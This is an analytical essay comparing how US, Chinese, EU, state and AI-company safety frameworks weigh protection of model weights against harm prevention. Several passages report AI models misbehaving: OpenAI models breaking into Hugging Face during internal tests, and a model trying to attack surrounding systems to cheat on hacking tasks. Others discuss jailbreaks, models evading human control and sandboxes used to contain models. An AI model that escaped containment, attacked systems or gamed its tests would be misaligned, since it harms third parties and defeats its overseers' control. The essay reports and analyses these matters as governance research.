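Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects that the US and Chinese governments could usefully discuss. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They tagged 430 passages by the risk each discussed and the policy it proposed, using a modified version of AGORA's codes. Two researchers then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled differences in their ratings by discussion.

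A "strong" rating meant that nearly all the material agreed. "Moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that the two sides mostly had different ideas or priorities. Only two risks, unreliable systems and too little information for users, were rated strong. Bias, systems that fail in unusual conditions, models that nobody can explain, dangerous abilities and poor cybersecurity were rated moderate, and privacy was rated weak.

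Theft of model weights was one of the clearer points of agreement on cybersecurity between Chinese and American documents. A 2021 report from Chinese AI laboratories raised the possibility of model theft, and a later report by the technology company Tencent described ways to protect weights and stop leaks inside a company. Under Executive Order 14110, the US government asked developers how they guarded their weights. Chinese documents discussed general weaknesses in AI software more widely than American ones did.

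The countries differed more on how AI might harm people. American documents addressed how much a model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon beyond what that person could find online. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but grouped the subject with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. A model could pass that kind of test by refusing to discuss the chemicals, even if a determined user could extract the knowledge from it. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the reference in a later draft.

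Documents from both countries mentioned models that copy themselves or evade human control, but American documents did so much more often. Agreement was also weak on restricting data and computing power, which is unsurprising since one country is trying to keep chips from the other.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest talks on keeping advanced models away from criminals and other groups outside government, since both sides want to prevent weight theft. This is plausible, but the two sides may agree less than they appear to, because each may be worried about theft by the other. The study did not code which potential thieves each document cited as the reason for protecting weights, so its results cannot separate fear of terrorists from fear of the rival government.

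The two sets of documents are also poorly matched. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order that President Trump has since revoked. Almost half of the 241 Chinese passages came from companies. Some apparent differences between the countries may therefore be differences between the executive branch and companies. The researchers did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders. Their ratings also show how similar the two sides' views were, but not how much attention either side gave to a subject.

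### How typical is the US federal pattern?

The table compares the main texts. Executive Order 14409 is included as the most recent detailed federal document on frontier models.

| Text | Weights and other assets | Harm to third parties | Reason for protecting assets | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Adequate" cybersecurity | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Systemic risk from misuse or attack | Binding |
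| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | 25 security objectives | Assess four named risks and decide whether they are acceptable | Same as Article 55 | Optional way to comply with Article 55 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; report incidents | Catastrophic harm | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, with faster reports | Catastrophic harm | Binding from January 2027 |
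| China's rules on generative AI | Separate training from public services | Reduce 31 content risks; file security assessments | Leaks and improper access | Binding measures, with a standard for detail |
| Executive Order 14409 | Keep models confidential during government tests | Defend computers; design a voluntary testing framework | Mainly national advantage, from the order's opening section | Instructions to agencies |

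None of these texts gives most of its space to asset security. The federal government differs from the EU and the two states mainly in its reasons for protecting AI assets and in how it uses its legal power. The EU and the two states protect model weights because a stolen model could injure people, and they place binding duties on developers for both security and safety. The federal government more often protects AI assets to preserve America's lead, and it reserves its strongest legal tools for exports. The withdrawn January 2025 federal framework was closer to the European approach, so the difference is partly due to the current administration.

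The United Kingdom, like the US federal government, has relied on voluntary cooperation. According to Özcan and colleagues, in July 2025 the UK government's recently renamed AI Security Institute tested advanced models, but the country had no framework aimed at open-weight models. They expected a British AI bill to borrow from the EU's AI Act.

International agreements have mostly been voluntary too. The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but neither signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Six countries and ten companies did, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

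The comparison probably makes the EU and the states look more focused on preventing harm than they are, because their texts are safety laws, where security rules are naturally justified on safety grounds. The EU protects trade secrets and controls sensitive exports under other laws, and American states have no export policy. A fairer comparison would use the trade and industrial policies of the EU and the US federal government, and might show more concern in the EU with keeping valuable technology at home.

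## How do AI companies' safety frameworks treat theft and harm?

The state laws and the EU code build on safety frameworks that AI companies had already begun to write for themselves. The evaluation organisation METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat theft mainly as one way a dangerous model could reach people who would use it to cause harm. Each framework combines measures against theft with measures against misuse, and largely lets the company's own leaders decide whether those measures are good enough.

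### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A framework starts with an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and defines the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. The company then tests its models for the ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies two sets of measures. Security measures keep intruders and disloyal staff from copying or altering the model's weights. Deployment measures limit what people can do with the model and what the model can do without permission. These deployment measures include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it.

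Companies need protections against both misuse and theft because a terrorist could get a model's help by tricking it through an ordinary account or by stealing its weights and training the model to stop refusing. Stealing weights is harder because it requires the skill to break into a well-defended network, while tricking a model takes an account and some persistence. Many of the companies' security decisions are based on this difference in difficulty.

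The frameworks cover only extreme harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. California's threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### The biological weapons threshold, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical abilities. A model crosses it if it can give novices (people with basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The framework compares this help with what novices could have done using the tools available in 2021.

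OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what it can do. The tests cover five stages, from the initial idea for a weapon to its release. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

If it has, OpenAI must protect the weights with 16 security practices, both during development and after release. Staff get access only to what their jobs require, changes to critical infrastructure need approval from several people, and a security team is on call around the clock. Outside auditors check the controls regularly.

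Before it releases the model, OpenAI must also show that malicious users could not use it to cause severe harm. It can rely on any of three claims, alone or together: the model reliably refuses, monitors catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends whether to release the model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

A higher threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI has to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

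Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) have similar thresholds but different requirements.

| Company | Whom the model would help | What the company does about weights | What it does about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Follows 16 security practices | Shows that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
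| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Aims for "Security level 2+" | Shows in a written safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic | People with, for example, a science degree | Maintains or improves its existing security controls | Keeps its filters at least as robust as the first version, vets users who want exemptions, and keeps testing for ways around the filters |

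"Security level 2+" is RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind says it doesn't recommend a higher level because the people who would gain most from help with a weapon are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the weights from a better-defended system. It therefore sets the level according to who might use a stolen model as a weapon, without considering that a foreign competitor might have far more to gain from the theft.

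Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. Its concern about biological weapons was that many people might get an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft by one of the few employees able to do it. The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to prevent biological attacks. But an employee who sold the weights to a competitor could cost Anthropic a great deal of money, so a policy meant to protect its property would be unlikely to exclude such insiders.

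Two other passages in Anthropic's policy fit this pattern. In October 2024 the company dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models from distillation, because those models had not reached dangerous thresholds. The current version also advises that developers under a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. Theft by such a competitor would still be expensive for the owner, so this advice makes sense only if the purpose of guarding weights is to prevent harm. By the two-question test, these measures belong in the top right cell.

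The frameworks show how much protection the companies think public safety requires, which may be less than they want for themselves. The companies may still care about their property, and they have good reason to guard it under their ordinary security programmes. Google DeepMind notes that its actual security may commonly exceed the levels in its framework.

### Exact rules and vague ones

OpenAI's framework is more exact about theft than about misuse. It requires the 16 security practices, whereas its detailed list of safeguards against malicious users is only illustrative. But most of the required practices, such as multi-factor authentication and patching software promptly, aren't specific to AI, and OpenAI doesn't state how strong an attacker they must stop. The misuse section has a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that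 the framework generally leaves out how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

The clearest imbalance in OpenAI's framework concerns models that speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This threshold requires only security controls. OpenAI says it will also need to have made progress on safety research by then, but it doesn't make that a requirement. By contrast, the High threshold for cyberattacks requires security controls and safeguards against misuse, plus safeguards against a misaligned model if OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company.

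Google DeepMind also sets firmer targets for security than for deployment. It recommends Security level 2+ for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, and level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Its deployment measures have no such scale, and staff choose safeguards, test them and submit an assessment for approval.

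However, Google does not have to meet the security targets if it decides that its security is adequate because it matches what other developers use for similar models, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It also considers the drawbacks of security. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google DeepMind expects interest from well-resourced states but concludes that stronger protection is probably not worth the "costs to innovation". In this case, commercial interest may favour less protection for an AI asset.

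Anthropic's current plan for the biological weapons threshold reverses the pattern. It describes filters, vetting and tests of its safeguards, but sums up its protection of weights as "a number of noteworthy security controls". An older, non-binding plan, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes, gives much more detail on security. It lists 17 kinds of security control and four layers of deployment safeguards. The controls include fake model weights that set off an alarm when an intruder accesses them. As with the EU code, the length of the list is a poor guide to priorities.

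### Who checks the company

OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts test models or safeguards when OpenAI considers it warranted and suitable testers are available. It is unclear how much the staff who do this work have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

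The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without identifying who makes the final decision. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the section as thin and the external accountability as limited, but supports the improved security standard.

Anthropic has the most detailed procedure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report, and at least 200 employees see an unredacted copy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, also receive each report, but they have to approve it only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

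Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request one. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. At all three companies, these arrangements cover both security and deployment measures, so neither theft nor misuse gets stricter review.

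### What happened when a model crossed the highest line

OpenAI's rule on Critical models had its first real test in August 2026. On August 7, the company concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the company's latest models. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until August 28 but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

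This was a real burden for a company in a hurry. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. But the company made its formal finding only after building the safeguards that would let it continue. OpenAI judged both the danger and the remedy itself, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the framework rather than the break-in.

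The tests published with the decision concern harm to third parties. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the prohibited requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. Another set of tests gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

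Much of the new security was also meant to contain the models. OpenAI began running model-written code in stronger sandboxes and cut off riskier work from the internet. These controls make it harder for outsiders to attack OpenAI's research systems and for a model inside those systems to attack anyone else. Because the same spending can count as both asset security and harm prevention, the two budgets would be hard to compare even if OpenAI published them.

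The break-in exposed a weakness in frameworks that tie most deployment measures to a model's release. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. But the models were in an internal test, and the company was not monitoring every training and testing run in which models used tools. Google DeepMind's framework likewise requires misuse safeguards only for external releases, although it covers some high-risk internal uses under misalignment. In August, OpenAI promised to revise its framework to cover training and deployment together.

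### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, later versions kept this promise until February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 replaced it with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do.

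Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the world may become less safe, because less careful companies would then set the pace of development. The argument is plausible, but any competing company can make it, and none of them would stop if they all relied on it.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close to having one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it must match those safeguards before going ahead. Neither commitment applies when a competitor without strong safeguards is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to keep going.

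The rewrite loosened security commitments too. Earlier versions attached specific lists of controls to each "AI Safety Level". Anthropic still maintains the protections it adopted under the third level, but it now mentions RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations to the industry. It recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

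For models that automate AI research, Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched them by April 2026, but a promise to start research is much weaker than a promise to meet a standard. Its plans for alignment are similar. It will systematically assess its models' behaviour, while the duty to make a strong case that they have no dangerous goals, or are unlikely to act on them, is in the industry list. Anthropic relaxed its commitments on both theft and alignment, whereas a company that cared most about its assets might have kept a firm rule on theft.

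Anthropic replaced some of its old commitments with public goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met one of these goals almost three months early by building an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses.

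Anthropic can still choose to pause, even though it dropped its promise to do so. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral. The public benefits from such a pause only as long as Anthropic chooses to continue it.

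### A framework written for regulators

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for OpenAI's approach. It covers the same four risk categories that the EU code requires its signatories to assess, including harmful manipulation, and has a separate chapter on security.

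In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions, and it continued to address the subject through its rules for using its products. About a year later, manipulation reappeared in a framework designed to show compliance with the law.

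Anthropic also handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so a company that breaks a promise found only in the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework may not face the same penalties.

### Do companies cover the risks that suit them?

Franklin rated 21 governance instruments on a scale from 0 to 3. Company frameworks received some of the highest ratings on alignment and security but scored poorly on broader social harms.

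| Risk category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Security and conflict | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutional | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Human and societal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.3 | 0.0 |

OpenAI scored 2.0 on security and conflict. The EU AI Act, although it is binding, scored only 1.3 on alignment and 0.5 on security.

Franklin infers that the companies cover risks that overlap with their commercial interests, because safe products let them keep building larger models. The companies neglect problems they contribute to, such as job losses and the concentration of economic power.

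Franklin also reports that no company framework received a 3 on any individual risk, but an average of 2.3 is impossible without at least one 3, so either that statement or the averages must be wrong. Franklin published the scores two days before Google DeepMind released its current framework, so that company's scores are for an earlier version. The large gap between the scores for alignment and economic harm would probably remain after a correction, since the current frameworks contain very little about jobs or market power.

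The gap comes partly from which documents Franklin scored. Safety frameworks are designed to deal with catastrophes, and companies put everyday harms in other policies. Google, for instance, has content rules on child safety, sexual content and medical information. Counting those rules would raise Google's score on social harm, but they wouldn't help workers who lose their jobs or competitors that can't afford enough chips.

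Manipulation is a better test of the inference, because Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for it and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't. Both companies sell chatbots to the public, so a shared commercial interest can't explain the difference. OpenAI's second framework suggests that legal requirements also affect which risks a company includes.

Safeguards can also hurt a company's business. OpenAI delayed its most capable model and warned customers that its new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. That is his own account, but *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an otherwise critical article, also credits the company with doing good things at substantial cost. A defender of Franklin's inference could reply that avoiding a disaster is good for business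 in the long run. This may be true, but by that reasoning almost any safeguard would count as self-interested, and no evidence could disprove the inference.

Commercial pressure is easier to see in what the frameworks allow when a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first find that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may consider competitors' weaker safeguards when it decides whether a release adds much risk, but its framework doesn't require it to announce this or to stay more protective than they are.

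## Why do some documents favour asset security?

None of the main texts compared so far gives most of its space to asset security, so the patterns to explain are narrower than a general preference for it. US federal texts usually protect AI assets to preserve America's lead, while the EU, California and New York do so to prevent harm. The federal government's binding rules on developers and chipmakers mostly concern exports, and its testing of models is voluntary. Some texts, including the EU code and OpenAI's framework, describe protection from theft more precisely than protection from misuse.

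Five explanations are plausible: lobbying by the owners of AI assets, rivalry between states, the tools regulators already have, the limits of a president's legal powers, and the shock of particular events. A good explanation should fit more than one document and account for the differences between administrations, between countries, and between binding and voluntary texts.

### Lobbying by owners

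In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule gives one industry a large gain and costs every other citizen a few dollars. Each firm has good reason to pay for lobbying, but a citizen would spend more learning about the rule than it costs them. A politician who refuses the industry angers a wealthy group and gains little public support. Stigler took part of this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups organise more easily than large ones (ProMarket, 2021). The idea is now known as regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

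One of Stigler's examples is close to AI policy. The United States once limited oil imports in the name of national defence, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler argued that a tariff would have served defence more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the money. Refiners preferred import quotas even to cash subsidies, because they would have had to share the subsidies with newcomers. His example suggests asking of any rule justified by national security whether a cheaper measure would have protected the country just as well.

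Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to restrict trucking. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His results on occupational licensing were even weaker. According to an article in ProMarket, he overclaimed when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

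If the theory holds for AI, owners should get the protection they want, and governments should rarely impose protection that owners would have to pay for. The owners do lobby. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* reports that Meta spent $5.9 million.

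The public is much less organised. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* gives the American total as 326 submissions. But turnout can be much higher, as when the White House published 10,068 responses to its 2025 consultation on the AI Action Plan.

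Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted those responses with a language model and read 45 of them closely. Technology companies mostly asked for American leadership, national security and light regulation, and often mentioned export controls. Anthropic stood out among the companies by arguing for safety. Advocacy groups and universities wrote more about harm, civil liberties and copyright. The close reading is more reliable than the automatic sorting, which put trade associations and banks under "civil society".

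The finished plan resembles what the companies asked for. More than 90 groups said that "Big Tech interests" had written it, and published a rival plan (Public Citizen's *People's AI Action Plan Launches*). But the resemblance is weak evidence of capture, because the president had ordered a plan for American leadership in AI before anyone commented and may have wanted the same things as the companies.

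Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies could capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence that nobody else can match. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations, and found that businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. Comments from universities, governments, advocacy groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. This is evidence against capture through written comments, but not against capture through lobbying, the press or testimony to Congress, where Tran and colleagues think industry has an enormous advantage.

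A bigger problem for the theory is that the owners of AI assets want different things. Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts chip exports, and its own lobbying reports list chip bills (Pritchard 2026, *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*). Developers such as Anthropic gain when the same restrictions slow their foreign competitors, and Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia did in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Either strict or loose chip rules could therefore count as a victory for some owners, so the theory can't explain why a government chose one over the other.

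The state laws are a better test. Stigler expected powerful industries to seek rules that keep newcomers out, but the main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to the largest developers. This isn't decisive, because Stigler also found that politics tends to favour small firms. In 1959 the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

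### Rivalry between states

Securitization theory, which a group of scholars called the Copenhagen School developed in the 1990s, treats security as a status that people give to a subject. If a leader presents something as a threat to survival and the audience accepts this, the leader can take exceptional measures that people would normally resist. The threat may be real, but the theory concerns what happens to a subject once people agree to call it a security matter.

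For example, the only public reason given for the secret directive to Anthropic in June 2026 was a reference to national security, whereas a government that recalled a car would have to explain the fault.

Treating AI as a security matter favours assets when the perceived threat is a rival country. If the danger is that China will overtake the United States, the exceptional measures will protect chips, weights and know-how. Calling AI a security matter does not by itself favour assets, since a leader could just as well describe AI-made bioweapons or uncontrollable models as the threat. Countries in the rivalry are therefore likely to protect their assets more than other countries do, and to keep doing so for as long as the rivalry lasts.

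*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that such claims succeed more easily when the audience has no experience to check them against. Very few people have seen a foreign intelligence service attack a data centre, whereas millions use chatbots at work and can judge a warning about them.

The wording of American documents fits this explanation well, since President Biden's security memorandum and President Trump's action plan both aim to keep America ahead. The rules fit it less well, because the Trump administration loosened them while the rivalry with China continued. It withdrew the control on model weights in May 2025 and relaxed its policy on chip sales in January 2026. Officials who agree that the country is in a race can still disagree about whether to win it by withholding technology or by selling it.

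The evidence from other countries is mixed. China is equally part of the rivalry, but its AI rules deal mainly with content. The EU's AI laws address harm, though its fear of theft may appear in other documents. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) describes how governments in the United States and Europe have adopted "research security" policies in response to the rise of China, citing risks such as espionage and the loss of intellectual property.

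Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that AI rules differ because each government turns a new threat into the kind of problem its institutions already handle, and that rivalry alone can't explain the differences. They measured which words appear unusually often near "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The most closely associated word was "health" in the EU, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. This fits with the EU regulating AI as a product, like a medical device, and China regulating it as a matter of public order.

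The evidence for the American result is weak. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-word window through the texts and counted the windows in which two words appeared together. A word used once falls into 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15, so the finding seems to depend on a single use of the word. The European link between "safety" and "health" is based on 715 windows and is much better supported.

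### The tools regulators already have

Some documents may favour asset security because officials know how to write rules for it that an inspector can check. An inspector can find out whether a company encrypts its stored model weights, who has access to them, and when the company last reviewed the access list. Alignment is much harder to put into a rule because no accepted test shows that a model has no dangerous aims.

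The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly suggests that risks may get more coverage in its own counts when technical or legal frameworks for them already exist. TechTarget makes the same argument about American policy. Security threats are easier to identify and assign to somebody, whereas nobody in particular is responsible for the concentration of power.

TechTarget also describes an MIT-led survey of 272 experts that makes it harder to argue that documents simply give more attention to more dangerous risks. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead within five years to a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or something comparable. For five risks, they put the chance above 10% even if people made better efforts to reduce them. Two of the five, environmental harm and the concentration of power, are among the least covered in MIT's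 collection of documents.

If documents favour asset security because ready tools exist for it, any text that covers both theft and misuse should be more exact about theft, regardless of its author or purpose. The EU code and OpenAI's framework both follow this pattern. The first helps companies comply with a binding law and the second is a company's own policy, so a shared legal status can't explain the pattern. Anthropic's current plan for biological weapons risks is an exception because it gives more detail on filters and vetting than on guarding model weights.

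This explanation accounts less well for whether a government acts at all. Executive Order 14409 contains no security standard for developers, although officials could have copied one from an existing list. Tools for measuring discrimination also exist, since employment lawyers have compared hiring rates between groups for decades, but few of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined mention discrimination. Asset security itself lacks tools at the top of RAND's scale. Anthropic calls its work on stopping the best-resourced attackers "moonshot" research, so a rule requiring such protection would be nearly as hard to write as one on alignment.

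### What a president can order

Presidents can use their existing powers to have the Commerce Department require export licences and to tell federal agencies how to buy and protect their computers, but only Congress, a state legislature or the courts can give an injured patient a new right to sue an AI developer. Tran and colleagues cite research that links deadlock in Congress to presidents' growing reliance on executive orders and agency rules, so AI policy increasingly comes from the executive branch, which has narrower powers.

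This would explain why the US federal government's strongest rules concern exports under both administrations, while new duties to the public come from legislatures. It also fits the states and the EU, since California has power over public safety but no export policy, and the EU can set safety rules for products throughout its market.

But President Biden also found legal grounds for some harm prevention, including the duty to report safety tests. President Trump revoked Biden's order, although he had the same statutes to work with. Legal authority limits what a president can do about harm, but Trump did less than the law allowed.

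Congress has the power to pass a liability law, but its AI laws come mostly through the annual defence act, which suits military and trade measures. This is partly because of deadlock, since few other bills are sure to pass. According to POGO, members have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. Under one classification, about half of them are aimed at "mitigating harms". If the harm bills fail more often than bills on chips and theft, that would support both the lobbying and deadlock explanations.

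Legal authority also affects the reasons officials give. An agency that relies on a statute about technological leadership, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did for its control on weights, must give reasons the statute recognises. Under the two-question test, those reasons would count as the rule's purpose, even if the officials who wrote the rule cared more about something else.

### What companies must tell investors

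Company filings show how much a legal requirement can shape a document. Every public company in the United States files an annual report called a 10-K, which must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

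The researchers then read the AI passages in filings from 50 companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, such as fines and the cost of complying with new laws, eight on competitive risks, such as falling behind other companies, five on risks to society and two on reputation. Two people coded each sentence independently and agreed well on legal and societal risks but less well on competitive ones.

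Even some of the "societal" sentences describe losses to the company. The energy technology firm Baker Hughes, for example, warned that attackers were using AI to make cyberattacks more sophisticated. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, AI's environmental effects or job losses caused by AI.

The companies had thought about these dangers. Alphabet, for example, owns Google DeepMind, whose safety framework is largely about dangerous capabilities. Alphabet's 10-K covers different risks because it focuses on what could hurt shareholders, while the framework focuses on what could hurt the public. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from admitting the harm their products could do.

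The filings are therefore weak evidence of what companies value, but they support the view that a document's content depends heavily on what the law requires. Under SB 53, developers must write about catastrophic harm to other people, and they can't comply by describing threats to their own profits.

### Events

A vivid event can change priorities quickly. In their study of 91 policies, Carvão and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that regulators overreact to some dangers and neglect others, partly because people judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind. If events drive AI policy, new documents should appear soon after an incident and address the same danger.

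Executive Order 14409 followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. The order addresses that danger specifically, covering models only for their cyber abilities. TechTarget calls it one of the most significant American actions on AI so far, but says "it took a cybersecurity scare to produce it".

That scare made officials worry about the computers that a model might attack, which is a matter of harm prevention rather than asset security. Other events in 2026 drew attention to assets. Allegations about chip smuggling preceded the push for new chip bills, and officials threatened sanctions over distillation within a week of Kimi K3's release. Then OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and two months later the major developers promised outside audits and better internal controls.

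Events therefore explain when several texts appeared and what they covered better than they explain any lasting preference. They explain less about the January 2025 control on weights, which the government justified mainly by warning of what stolen models could do. How a government reacts also depends on the rules it already has. News about Mythos Preview reached Europe too, but the EU had less reason to improvise because it already had binding duties on the most capable models.

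### Is there a bias to explain?

Another view is that AI documents cover harm less because other laws already deal with it, so a count of AI documents alone misses most of the law on harm. Injured people can sue for negligence or over a defective product. Criminal law covers fraud and hacking, and an employer who discriminates breaks civil rights law whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. New documents then have to cover only what the older laws missed, such as sending model weights abroad.

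Another argument is against adding more laws to prevent harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from new technology may ask the dominant companies for advice, and those companies have their own interests. The resulting law could end up protecting them.

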